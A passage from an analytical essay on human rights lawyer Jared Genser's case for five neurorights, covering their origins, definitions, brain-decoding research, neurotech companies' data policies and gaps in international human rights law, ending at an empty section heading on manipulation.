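# Jared Genser's Case for Five Neurorights

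## What the five neurorights are and how Genser came to argue for them

Neurorights are proposed human rights that would protect people from the misuse of neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or alter activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system. Scholars have drawn up several lists of neurorights, and the best known has five: mental privacy, personal identity, agency (also called free will), fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. The chief advocates of this list are Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and Jared Genser, an international human rights lawyer based in Washington.

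Genser became known for getting political prisoners released and has represented five Nobel Peace Prize winners for free, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jared Genser* profile. He runs Perseus Strategies, a public interest law firm, and has taught law at Georgetown University as an adjunct professor. He founded the Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit, with Yuste and Jamie Daves, a managing partner at Everyone, Inc. Genser's firm is also the foundation's outside counsel, according to Perseus Strategies' *Neurorights Foundation* page. He therefore writes about neurorights as an advocate for a client, though Yuste says Genser is unpaid. He has written nearly all of this work with co-authors.

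Genser and Yuste met after each had won a leadership award from the Tällberg Foundation in Sweden. Yuste told EFF, the American digital rights group, in August 2025 that someone on the award committee had decided they should talk. They had a one-hour call, probably in 2020. Genser had known almost nothing about neurotechnology, and he told the news organisation Coda Story that the call completely changed his view of this century's human rights problems. When he heard that Yuste's laboratory had made mice react to an image that was not there, he thought of *The Matrix*. By early 2021 the two were publishing together.

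### Reading from a brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, links a brain to a computer or another device outside the body. It can record brain activity ("reading") or change it ("writing"). An invasive BCI requires surgery because its electrodes sit inside the body. In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), an essay for the policy journal *Horizons*, Yuste, Genser and Herrmann give two familiar examples, the cochlear implant and the deep brain stimulator that helps people with Parkinson's disease to move. A non-invasive BCI is worn on the head as a helmet, a headband or a pair of glasses. Many of these use electroencephalography (EEG), which detects the brain's electrical signals through the scalp.

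Much of Genser's case rests on how differently the law treats implants and wearable devices. Implants count as medical devices, but in most countries a headband sold for meditation or gaming counts as a consumer product, even if it records the same sort of signal as hospital equipment. Genser told EFF that in the United States, implants need a license from the Food and Drug Administration and health privacy law covers their data, while about thirty wearable devices are sold to consumers without either control.

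Neural data is the information that a device records from a person's nervous system. On its own it is a long string of measurements, and nobody can see a word or a mood in it by looking. Decoding means using a trained algorithm to infer words, images, intentions or moods from it. The training goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers record a volunteer's brain activity while the volunteer hears, sees or attempts something they already know, such as a particular story.
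2. The algorithm adjusts itself until it can link patterns in the recording with the words or meanings of the story.
3. The volunteer hears a new story, and the algorithm has to reconstruct it from the brain activity alone.
4. Researchers compare the output with the real story.

Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* describes one such decoder. Volunteers listened to hours of podcasts inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The decoder then used GPT-1, an early language model, to help turn scans taken as they heard an unfamiliar story into text. The text is an inference and may be a poor one, but a better algorithm could later extract more from a recording that reveals little today.

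### Why treaties

Genser told EFF that he wants both ethical codes and "hard law", which binds governments and companies and which citizens can enforce. Human rights treaties are hard law because a state that ratifies one takes on a legal duty to respect its terms. The most relevant here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966, which 173 countries had joined by the time of the *Horizons* essay. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The more famous Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is not itself legally binding.

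Genser says ratification makes a treaty's rights enforceable inside each country. But his own country, the United States, ratified the ICCPR with a declaration that the covenant's main articles would not be directly enforceable in American courts without further legislation.

The ICCPR dates from 1966 and doesn't mention brain scanners, so how it applies to them depends on interpretation. Each major UN human rights treaty has a treaty body, a committee of independent experts that monitors how states comply with it. The ICCPR's is the Human Rights Committee. Treaty bodies sometimes publish general comments, which explain how they interpret particular provisions. A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and governments give it weight. It is also the easiest way to apply an old treaty to new technology, because the committee can write one without asking every state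 to renegotiate the text.

### From four priorities to five rights

The list predates Genser's involvement. In May 2017 Yuste gathered 25 neuroscientists, engineers, clinicians and ethicists at Columbia's Morningside campus. That November, Yuste, the philosopher Goering and their colleagues published the "Morningside Group" recommendations in *Nature* as *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*. The priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity (counted as one), augmentation, and bias. Treating agency and identity separately makes five.

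The items changed more in status than in number. In the *Nature* paper, Yuste, Goering and their colleagues want identity and agency protected as "basic human rights", and they use "neurorights" only for the treaty clauses that would do this. They also believe that citizens have a right to keep neural data private, but they propose rules on consent and trade to protect it. People's data would be shared only if they opted in, and its sale would be strictly limited, on the model of laws against selling organs. For augmentation, they ask for guidelines on which technologies people may use and in what settings. They raise equitable access as one worry among several, along with social pressure to adopt enhancements and the prospect of an "augmentation arms race" between militaries. For bias, they recommend countermeasures in machine learning and a say for marginalised users in device design.

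By March 2020 all of this had become a list of rights. Yuste had founded the NeuroRights Initiative at Columbia, and SharpBrains' *Will these five NeuroRights help harness emerging neurotechnologies for the common good?* reproduces a university release that sets out five. Genser leaves this step out of his later accounts. In a September 2022 article he credited the Morningside Group with identifying five neurorights in 2017, and in 2025 he told EFF that the group's *Nature* review had named five areas of concern. He therefore presents fair access and protection from bias as part of the original list, although they began as policy advice.

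The group did not coin the word either. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno introduced "neuroright" in April 2017, a month before the Columbia meeting, according to Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, which is a history by one of the participants. They were building on earlier work about "cognitive liberty", which Wrye Sententia had defined in 2004 as the right to control one's own consciousness. In BioMed Central's *A new category of human rights*, Ienca and Andorno propose four rights:

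- Cognitive liberty lets people make free and competent decisions about using neurotechnology, and protects them from its coercive use.
- Mental privacy protects brain data from collection and intrusion without consent.
- Mental integrity protects people from harmful manipulation of their mental activity.
- Psychological continuity protects personality from outside alteration without consent, even where the alteration does no direct harm.

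Only mental privacy has the same name on both lists. Ienca and Andorno do not list access or bias, and the Columbia list has no explicit right to decide whether to use neurotechnology. The two groups are on fairly good terms. The Neurorights Foundation includes Ienca on its *Academic Supporters* page and treats both 2017 papers there as founding texts of its scholarly network. Ienca credits Yuste's group with moving the subject from legal analysis to policy advocacy, but notes that their first paper did not work out what the rights meant or what justified them.

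### What each right says

The *Horizons* essay was an early attempt to supply definitions, and Genser's first as a co-author. Stephanie Herrmann, the third author, was then a law student working at his firm. They define the five as follows:

- **Identity:** "the ability to control both one's physical and mental integrity".
- **Agency:** "the freedom of thought and free will to choose one's own actions".
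- **Mental privacy:** "the ability to keep thoughts protected against disclosure".
- **Fair access to mental augmentation:** the ability to ensure that improvements to sensory and mental capacity through neurotechnology are "distributed justly in the population".
- **Protection from algorithmic bias:** "the ability to ensure that technologies do not insert prejudices".

Defining a right as an ability is odd, because no individual can ensure that benefits reach a whole population justly. Only governments could come close, and the definition doesn't specify who owes what to whom. Ienca separately objects that the definition of agency conflates three ideas. Agency is the capacity to act, and free will is a disputed philosophical thesis about whether people can choose between courses of action. Both describe what people can do, and Ienca finds it unclear how an entitlement follows from them.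 He also distinguishes fair access and protection from bias from the other rights, as conditions that help to realise those rights but don't themselves protect the mind.

The wording was different in 2020 and had changed again by the time Yuste recited the list to Coda Story. That interview appeared in an issue called "Captured", probably around spring 2025, since Coda Story (2025) released an audio series of the same name on 3 April 2025. The conversation may be some months older, because Genser says in it that Apple filed a patent for earbuds with EEG sensors "last year", and in August 2025 he told EFF that the filing was two years old.

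| Right | Columbia initiative, 2020 | Yuste to Coda Story, about spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Technology must not disrupt the sense of self or blur the line between a person's own processing and outside inputs | "Mental integrity": no one can change a person's identity or consciousness |
| Agency | People control their own decisions, without manipulation by external neurotechnologies | Behaviour follows a person's own volition, not external influences |
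| Mental privacy | Data from measuring neural activity stays private, with strict rules on its sale, transfer and use | No one can decode the content of brain activity without consent |
| Fair access | Global guidelines ensure fair and just access | Access to augmentation is fair and equal |
| Algorithmic bias | Countermeasures are the norm in machine learning, and user groups contribute to design | Protection from bias and discrimination, explained as a safeguard against interference in mental activity |

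Some of these differences would affect the outcome of legal cases. Suppose a company sells a customer's raw EEG recordings and nobody decodes them. The 2020 wording covers the sale because it protects the data. The *Horizons* definition might not cover it, because no thought has been disclosed, and the Coda wording might not either, because nothing has been decoded. The Neurorights Foundation has since gone back to protecting "data about their mental activity" on its website, which seems safer.

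"Mental integrity" can be confusing, because Ienca and Andorno use the phrase for protection from harm and call what Yuste describes "psychological continuity." Yuste's account of bias is harder to reconcile with an example in *Horizons*, in which a hiring algorithm discriminates against an applicant because it misinterprets her brain data. Nobody has interfered with her mental activity, so if interference were the test, she would have no claim, and the right would add little to those of identity and agency. Yuste was speaking in a conversation that Coda edited for length, so this is probably loose phrasing and not a change of doctrine. The Foundation's website still refers to biases that technologies insert or amplify.

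### The argument in outline

Whatever the wording, Yuste and Genser rely on the same argument:

1. Neurotechnology, combined with AI, can read and alter what goes on in people's minds, or soon will.
2. This endangers five distinct interests: mental privacy, identity, agency, fair access to augmentation, and freedom from algorithmic bias.
3. Present law does not secure those interests.
4. So the law must change.

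The opening premise combines two forecasts with different dates. In the Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights* (2021), Yuste called decoding "pretty urgent" because portable brain scanners were already on sale, but he thought writing to human brains was "at least a decade or two" away. The case for mental privacy depends only on decoding, while the case for agency and identity depends more on writing, and therefore on extrapolating from laboratory animals and patients with implants.

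Yuste, Genser and Herrmann concede that not all five interests are unique to neurotechnology. They single out mental privacy and human agency as the two challenges that no other technology presents, and they accept that fairness and data security also arise with genomics and AI. Someone firmly opposed to biased algorithms can still ask why brain data needs a separate right against bias, when a general rule on algorithms might be enough.

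The *Horizons* essay argues that present law falls short largely by pointing to what the law doesn't mention. It objects that the general comment on Article 17 mentions neither technology nor the privacy of thoughts. The comment, from 1988, does leave out the privacy of thoughts, but it covers wiretapping and personal information held on computers. The essay also objects that the general comment on Article 18 doesn't mention technological means. But as Ienca points out, the Human Rights Committee reads Article 18 as allowing no limitations on freedom of thought, and a protection without exceptions does not obviously need a list of forbidden technologies. The essay's better point is that the existing terms are so general that it is hard to know what they rule out. The Foundation pressed this point in a 2022 report that found the treaties ill-equipped, and a UN report of October 2026 also warns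 that neurotechnology is outpacing human rights law, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

The conclusion leaves open what kind of change is needed, and Genser's side has changed its position on this. In 2021 he, Yuste and Herrmann wrote of a "need for new human rights to be created". The Foundation now states that it does not advocate new human rights, and that its approach is to interpret and clarify existing ones and to amend existing laws.

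## Mental privacy and the decoding of brain activity by AI

To make the case for mental privacy, Genser and Yuste have to show that AI can decode people's thoughts or soon will be able to, that companies already hold people's brain data, and that human rights law does too little to prevent its misuse.

### Genser's forecast

Genser told Coda Story to expect, "within the next few years", wearable BCIs that turn thought into text at 75–80 words a minute with 90% accuracy. He imagines someone dictating a message through earbuds without touching a phone.

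So far only surgical implants have reached that speed. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, cite one from 2023 that decoded 79 words a minute with 15.2% of characters wrong. Genser is therefore predicting that a wearable will match that implant's speed and probably make fewer mistakes. His predicted date has also slipped. Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022), in *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, expected wearables that could turn silent words into text "within a few years". Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) gave the same estimate in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, as did Genser in the Coda interview.

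### Silent speech, read through implants

The closest anyone has come to reading silent thought is in people with brain implants. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which directs movement. All four had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling muscles. For up to an hour, three of them imagined saying sentences shown on a screen. The researchers trained a decoder on recordings of their brain activity during this task and on older ones of the same people trying to speak aloud.

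With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

Those participants were co-operating. The researchers also tested whether the electrodes pick up thoughts that nobody has asked for, using tasks that people tend to talk themselves through. One woman memorised three arrows and then repeated the sequence with a joystick. The researchers could partly decode the arrows from a speech area of her brain, but not when she copied the same kind of movements from a line drawing, so she had probably been saying "up, right, up" to herself. Two other participants counted shapes, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. But when the prompt was something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, and Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from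 free thought.

These decoders can't be trained on someone who refuses surgery or refuses to rehearse sentences. Someone who has already co-operated in order to communicate is more exposed, because even a decoder trained only on attempted speech recovered some inner speech. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. They locked another until the user thought of a keyword, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy. Both safeguards are software, so they protect users from accidental disclosure but not from whoever controls the software.

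### Typing, read from outside the skull

The best results without surgery come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Lévy and colleagues, most of them at Meta, recorded 35 skilled typists for about an hour each as they typed sentences they had just memorised. Their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG, the method that consumer headbands use. The study has since appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* with an average MEG error of 29%, according to Dolan's *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (2026). InfoQ (2026) gives 65% for EEG.

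Meta released Brain2Qwerty v2 in June 2026. Nine volunteers supplied about 90 hours of recordings, far more per person than for the first version. The new model gets 39% of words wrong on average, and 22% for the best participant, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. InfoQ reports that it gets 61% of words right, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. That is fast progress, but accuracy falls short of Genser's 90% even for the best participant, and the scanner fills a room. It is also unclear whether the system works in real time. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that it cannot, while Meta, in a statement quoted in Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery*, calls it "capable of real-time sentence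 decoding".

Lévy and colleagues found that the first version of the decoder tended to confuse letters that sit close together on the keyboard, which suggests that it relies mainly on the brain's commands to the fingers. It also needed the timing of each keystroke. It recovered only what a person was already typing, so an unwilling person could defeat it by not typing.

Reconstructing language that people hear is harder than reconstructing what they type. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a system that got 65.8% of characters wrong after ten hours of MEG recordings per listener. The best result in the survey for implants that decode attempted speech is about 5% of words wrong.

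Wearables are further behind. 陆 (2026), in *戴个80克头环就能“意念打字”，1分钟可以打20多个字符*, reports on an 80-gram headband that types just over 20 characters a minute. In Genser's reports, 90 characters equal 18 words, so this is about four words a minute. Engineers at Rutgers University have made typing with an EEG cap faster by having a language model suggest whole phrases. The options flash on a screen, and the cap detects a signal called the P300 when the one the user is attending to lights up. 张 (2026) points out in *无需逐字拼写* that the system recognises deliberate choices and does not read arbitrary thoughts.

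No wearable device comes close to Genser's figures, and better algorithms alone may not be enough, since the same algorithm made about twice as many errors with EEG as with MEG. Lévy and colleagues think lighter MEG sensors could make the method wearable. Such sensors would do more to make Genser's forecast come true than another language model would.

### Pictures turned into captions

A decoder of inner speech can only catch thoughts that come in words. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, went after the rest:

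1. Volunteers watched videos while a scanner recorded their brain activity.
2. Horikawa trained models to translate that activity into the numerical features that a language model computes from captions of the videos.
3. For a new recording, a program started from candidate text and replaced words until the features of the text matched those decoded from the brain.

The resulting sentences described what people had watched and, in a further test, what they recalled. The method worked even without data from the brain's main language areas. This is closer to what Genser fears than any decoding of typing, because the person has not put the memory into words. It still depends on someone lying in a scanner, watching the training videos and recalling a scene. Jerry Tang and colleagues, who built the fMRI podcast decoder, tested consent directly and found that they needed the person's co-operation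 both to train the decoder and to use it.

### Two errors in the authors' evidence

Genser, Herrmann and Yuste made their case in 2022 with weaker examples, two of which are wrong. They write that in 2018 the MIT Media Lab used an "invasive BCI" to turn thoughts into typed messages. That device, AlterEgo, has electrodes that rest on the skin of the face and jaw and pick up the faint nerve and muscle signals that arise when the wearer silently says a word. It needs no surgery and doesn't record from the brain.

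The report also cites a study with "91% accuracy in using EEGs" to predict suicidal thoughts, but the study, published by Marcel Just and colleagues in 2017, used fMRI. This mistake was avoidable, and it matters because anyone can buy an EEG headband, while an fMRI scanner is hospital equipment. The journal retracted the paper in 2023, after the report came out, because of flaws in the study's machine-learning method.

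Genser and colleagues make a similar slip in their 2024 survey, where they write that researchers used MEG and EEG to "decode speech with up to 72.5% accuracy". Lévy and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that research, report that the right snippet of speech was among the system's ten best guesses up to 41% of the time, a measure called "top-10" accuracy. Picking from a list is much easier than transcribing speech. All three slips make brain-reading look more advanced than it was.

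### What consumer companies may do with the data

For their 2024 survey, Genser, Damianos and Yuste chose 30 companies whose wearable devices record neural data and can be bought online without a doctor's involvement. They compared each company's privacy policies and user agreements with international data protection standards and sent questions to the companies, eleven of which replied.

The documents are poor. Only 13 companies mention neural data. For eight companies, the only policy a customer can read before buying the device covers the website, not the device. Fourteen explicitly let customers delete their data, six mention encryption, and five promise to tell customers about a security breach.

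The survey's best-known figure is that 29 of the 30 companies can share data with third parties. This combines 20 companies whose policies allow sharing in some circumstances with nine whose policies are unclear. The remaining company rules it out. The survey's claim that more than 85% may be able to sell data similarly combines two companies that imply they do with 24 that don't mention selling. The other four say they don't sell data. A cautious customer might well assume the worst when a policy is silent, but that doesn't always mean the company is allowed to share or sell data. In the European Union, for example, a company needs a legal ground for sharing personal data whatever its policy says.

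Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only policy documents and make no claims about what companies intend. They did not trace any data leaving a device. Later retellings omit these limits. Spichak, in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, reports that clicking "I agree" on 29 of the agreements would give the company "any rights to the data", and quotes Yuste calling the agreements "predatory", but nine unclear policies cannot support that account.

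The survey shows that customers can't find out what happens to their recordings. Laboratory EEG decodes sentences so badly that these recordings can't currently yield anything close to a transcript of anyone's thoughts. The greater worry is how long companies will keep them.

### Why Article 17 may not cover a stored recording

Article 17 of the ICCPR lets a state interfere with privacy if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Genser, Herrmann and Yuste accept that mass surveillance of brain activity would probably already fail this test, and that the article requires states to protect people from companies. Their objection concerns properly obtained data.

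Suppose a government clinic records a patient's EEG to check for epilepsy and keeps the file. Ten years later it lawfully passes the file to another agency. By then a better decoder can extract signs of depression from the recording, so the clinic has disclosed information it didn't know the file contained. Genser and his co-authors argue that the Human Rights Committee has not limited lawful disclosures to relevant information, so the patient may have no claim. They see a similar gap in European law, where a company may refuse to erase data it needs for legitimate business purposes.

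Mental privacy is the strongest part of their legal argument, and recent work supports its technical premise. In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) ranked candidate words for four collections of MEG recordings. Their system placed the right word in its top ten 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points more than an earlier published system. Part of the gain came from changing only the rule that turns brain features into words, which required no new scans of the volunteers.

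Later analysis can recover only so much from a recording. Some apparent progress in decoding has nothing to do with the brain. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports that a decoder scored nearly as well on synthetic signals as on real ones because it was exploiting the timing of the words. Algorithms also can't extract what the sensor failed to pick up, so an old headband recording probably has less left to decode than an old MEG scan.

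Genser and colleagues propose fairly modest remedies. The Committee could tell states to collect only "narrowly relevant" data. It could also adapt a UN expert's guidance on genetic data, under which the holder destroys the data once it has served its purpose, unless the person agrees otherwise. Either rule could go into a general comment or into the neural-data statutes some American states now have.

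### The painless confession

The most memorable example comes from the Convention against Torture, a 1984 UN treaty. The convention defines torture as intentionally causing severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, when a public official is involved or acquiesces.

In one hypothetical case, police put a wearable BCI on a sleeping suspect, and it turns the suspect's thoughts into text, including an admission of guilt. The police are officials acting intentionally to get a confession, but the suspect feels nothing, so the act lacks the severe pain or suffering that the Convention against Torture requires. Forced surgery to implant a BCI would meet that requirement. Genser and colleagues doubt that the painless version would count even as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, as treaty bodies now interpret those words. The convention's ban on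 using statements obtained by torture might then not apply either, which would give police a reason to prefer the wearable.

They are right about the definition of torture, but other law could still protect a suspect from having their brain activity decoded by force. Article 14 of the ICCPR gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right not to be "compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt", and it doesn't require pain. They discuss Article 14 mainly in terms of the presumption of innocence and don't address this clause. The clause might not settle the matter, because many courts let police take blood or DNA from a suspect by force on the ground that a sample is not testimony. A judge would have to decide whether a brain recording is more like a blood sample or an answer to a question. Decoded sentences look much more like an answer, so the suspect would have a good case.

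The scenario is also technically remote, since the suspect would first have to help train the decoder. A recognition test, which the authors also mention, is a nearer possibility. Police could show a suspect a photograph of the murder weapon and look for a P300, the signal the Rutgers cap detects. This would reveal much less than a confession, but an investigator could try it with existing equipment.

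### Is mental privacy absolute?

Genser and colleagues write that mental privacy "is absolute", which in human rights law means that the right has no exceptions. The ban on torture, for example, is absolute and applies even in war. Genser and colleagues also write that a state which interferes with mental privacy without consent should be treated as committing cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

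On Article 14, however, they write that courts and police should not collect neurological data without consent "except under the narrowest circumstances", which the law must regulate. The two statements can't both be true as they stand, because if taking the data is inhuman treatment, no statute can authorise it, however narrow. In a footnote, they add to the difficulty by suggesting polygraph law as a guide and noting that American courts have sometimes let employers and police require polygraph tests.

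One solution is to separate the recording from its interpretation. A court could order a brain scan to check a defendant for a tumour without anyone learning what the defendant thinks. Mental privacy would then be absolute for the contents of thought, as freedom of thought is under Article 18, while neural data would have the qualified protection of Article 17. This would also let a public hospital perform an EEG on an unconscious adult who needs one before anyone can find a guardian. But the report never makes this distinction, and its polygraph comparison conflicts with it, because a polygraph is meant to find out what someone is hiding. Elsewhere, the report says that mental privacy "should be" an absolute right, which is easier to defend because it is a proposal.

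### Should the law wait for the technology?

The philosopher Stephen Rainey objects that claims about mind-reading are regularly overblown. He argues that neurotechnology records signals from which an algorithm predicts mental states, but doesn't reveal their contents. In his view, the danger is how companies use the data, so revising data law would be enough. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who directs the digital rights group Derechos Digitales in Chile, likewise complained to Spichak of "highly exaggerated claims" by some supporters of neurorights.

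The errors in the 2022 report support them, as does the gap between Genser's forecast and any existing wearable. Rainey's distinction between reading and predicting is less reassuring, because Kunz and colleagues' decoder also predicts words, and a correct prediction discloses what the person was silently saying. Even when it is wrong, a prediction can lead to someone losing a job or being denied a fair trial.

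Genser, Herrmann and Yuste wrote before Rainey, but they had already addressed this objection. They cite a UN expert's finding that decoding is much less accurate in the real world than its publicity suggests, and that it reportedly cannot passively decode thoughts that researchers haven't defined in advance. They answer that success in the laboratory shows where the technology is going, and that the UN should fill the gaps before it gets there.

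The case for regulating early is persuasive for stored data, because a rule passed after the decoder exists can't recall recordings that companies have already sold. Limits on collection and storage would also do little harm if Genser's forecast proved wrong. An absolute ban needs more evidence, since a badly drafted one could obstruct medical uses that already help patients. The same UN expert warned against "knee-jerk" regulation for that reason.

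## Identity, agency, fair access and protection from bias

Mental privacy is the easiest of the five rights to turn into law, because a judge can usually establish whether someone decoded a brain recording without permission. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, tested the Columbia initiative's website definitions of all five rights against criteria for new human rights that the lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984. The two most relevant criteria are that a new right should be precise enough to give people identifiable claims and duties, and that it should add something to existing law. Bublitz concluded that none of the five passed and that lobbying for them should stop.

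The two criteria are hard to meet together. Each of these four rights seems new when stated vaguely, but once someone specifies what it forbids, an older law often already forbids the same thing.

### Identity

The 2017 *Nature* paper treated identity and agency as one priority, but one of its examples helps to distinguish them. A man who had used an implanted electrode for seven years to treat his depression began to wonder about the way he behaved towards other people. He couldn't tell whether a remark he later thought inappropriate had come from the device, his depression or himself. Nobody was controlling him, so he arguably still had his agency, but he had lost confidence about who he was.

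Genser and colleagues describe the case more firmly in their 2022 report on human rights treaties. They write that the man's behaviour "changed" and that this disrupted his sense of self, although he had said only that he was unsure.

The report ranks identity as the "worst protected" of the five rights. Several treaties mention identity or something close to it, but none explains what would count as disrupting a person's sense of self. The Convention on the Rights of the Child protects a child's identity, "including nationality, name and family relations", but does not specify whether this includes the child's mental faculties. Article 18 of the ICCPR protects "conscience", but neither the treaty nor its general comment defines the word. Genser and colleagues want the Human Rights Committee to define it in a way that protects mental identity.

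That would stretch the word "conscience" a long way, because in Article 18 it mostly concerns moral conviction, as when someone refuses military service. A definition might help a patient whose implant changed his moral beliefs, but it would do little for one who became tactless. Article 17, on privacy, is a better place to start. In a 1994 case about two Dutch men who wanted Hindu surnames, the Committee described privacy as the sphere in which a person can freely express his or her identity.

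Genser and colleagues also find some protection in Article 1 of the ICCPR, which they mistakenly read as giving individuals a right to self-determination. The article gives that right to "all peoples", and the Committee has held that individuals can't bring complaints under it. The ICCPR therefore protects identity even less than the report suggests. But Bublitz points out that the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, already requires states to protect everyone's identity.

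Taken literally, the right to identity, as Yuste worded it to Coda Story, would forbid many treatments for severe depression, since patients often seek them to think and feel differently. Ienca and Andorno avoid this problem by forbidding only changes made without consent.

Consent can be difficult too. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man whose brain stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He could move while it was on, but he ran up debts and couldn't make competent decisions. When it was off, he was competent but bedridden. The doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to live with it on, in a psychiatric hospital. A right to identity could not have settled which state was his real self, so the doctors needed a rule about when to ask him.

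Bublitz also argues that if the 2020 ban on blurring the line between a person and outside inputs stops people from connecting themselves to machines when they want to, it is a duty and not a right. He asks whether the right would cover a refugee child who sees her parents drown, since that experience could disrupt her sense of self as badly as any implant.

A narrower, workable version of the right to identity would require anyone who supplies a device that alters brain activity to warn users that it might change their personality, let them stop using it, and get their consent before changing its settings. Medical law already requires much of this in hospitals. The right would add most for consumers who buy headsets directly from companies for transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, because medical law is less likely to protect them.

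### Agency and the mouse experiment

Yuste says the right to free will should "prevent situations like what we did to those mice". The experiment he means is the one that made Genser think of *The Matrix*. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, worked with mice whose neurons carried two added genes. One made the neurons glow when they were active, and the other made them fire when a laser hit them. The experiment went as follows:

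1. The researchers limited each mouse's water and held its head still in front of a screen. They trained it to lick a spout when it saw moving stripes (the "Go" image) and to hold back when the stripes ran at right angles to these ("No-Go").
2. They recorded the visual cortex and found a group of about 14 neurons that fired together in response to the Go image.
3. A statistical model picked out the neurons in this group that were most likely to set off the rest.
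4. The researchers stimulated chosen neurons with a laser and recorded whether the mouse licked.

They ran three tests, each with six mice. In the first two, performance is the percentage of Go images a mouse licked for minus the percentage of No-Go images it wrongly licked for.

| What the mouse saw | Neurons stimulated | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| A clear Go image | 6 to 13 outside the Go group | Fell from 81.5% to 66.8% |
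| A faint Go image | At least two from the Go group | Rose from 58.3% to 82.6% |
| A grey screen | Two from the Go group | 70.8% when the whole group fired, 18.3% when only part of it did |

In the last test, the famous one, stimulating two neurons made the whole group fire in only about 5% of trials. Yuste told Coda Story that the mice behaved exactly as if they were looking at the image. This fairly describes the successful trials but leaves out the rest.

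More than one laboratory has reported the basic finding. Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, also got mice to make correct choices by stimulating neurons tuned to particular stripes. According to the review *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, other groups have stimulated 10 to 30 neurons at a time.

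It is less clear that these experiments threaten free will. In *Horizons*, Yuste and colleagues write that scientists can make a mouse eat "even if the mouse did not want to eat". Other researchers have altered feeding by stimulating deeper parts of the brain. But the mice in Yuste's laboratory were thirsty and had learned that licking brought water, so his experiment couldn't show that a laser can make an animal act against its wishes. The laser probably gave them a false perception, and they then did what they wanted. Doing this to a person would be more like deceiving them than controlling their actions.

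### From mice to people

Genser recalls Yuste warning him that what works in a mouse today could work in a chimpanzee tomorrow and then in a human. A version in monkeys had appeared before the mouse paper. In *Long-term all-optical interrogation of cortical neurons in awake-behaving nonhuman primates*, Ju, Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained two macaques to move their eyes when a white dot flashed on a screen, then replaced the dot with a laser pulse to the visual cortex. The monkeys responded correctly in 99% and 96% of trials, looking towards the spot in their field of view that matched the stimulated patch of brain. They responded far less often when the laser hit a patch without the added gene.

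Stimulating the monkeys' brains with a laser was much more reliable than stimulating two neurons in a mouse, but also cruder. The laser lit about a square millimetre of cortex without producing a chosen picture, and the monkeys indicated only that something had appeared and roughly where.

Doing the same to a person would require injecting a virus carrying the genes into the brain, replacing a piece of skull with a window, and holding the person's head still under a microscope. Nobody could do that secretly, and doing it by force would already be a serious crime. Carrillo-Reid said the methods were "still far" from use in patients, according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *In New Study, DSI Researchers Controlled Behavior in a Mouse’s Brain*.

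Genser agrees that implanting images in people is "still far off", but in the same interview he predicts that within "just a few years" a wearable cap could torture someone at the flip of a switch. He reasons that implants can already reduce chronic pain by turning neurons off, so a device could also turn them on. He doesn't explain how a cap would reach neurons that now require an implant. People who already have stimulators face a more immediate danger, because anyone who gained control of the settings could change their movement or mood without further surgery.

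### What Article 9 covers

Article 9 of the ICCPR protects "liberty and security of person". Genser and colleagues point out that the Human Rights Committee takes liberty of person to mean freedom from bodily confinement, such as detention. On this reading, if police used a device to stop a man from deciding to leave his house, he would keep his liberty because the door would be unlocked and no one would be holding him.

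The report is right about liberty, but the man could still rely on security of person, which the Committee defines as freedom from injury to body and mind, including "bodily and mental integrity". The report finds it unclear whether this covers a device that causes no pain or lasting damage and that its target never notices. It suggests that a general comment could settle this by stating that taking over someone's decisions is itself an injury to mental integrity. This is one of the report's better proposals because it would close a specific gap with one sentence.

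Article 8, which bans forced labour, and Article 19, which forbids any effort to coerce someone into holding an opinion, would also help protect agency. The report ranks agency as the "best protected" of the five rights. Its review of the treaties weakened the argument for new human rights that the same three authors had based on agency a year earlier.

### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

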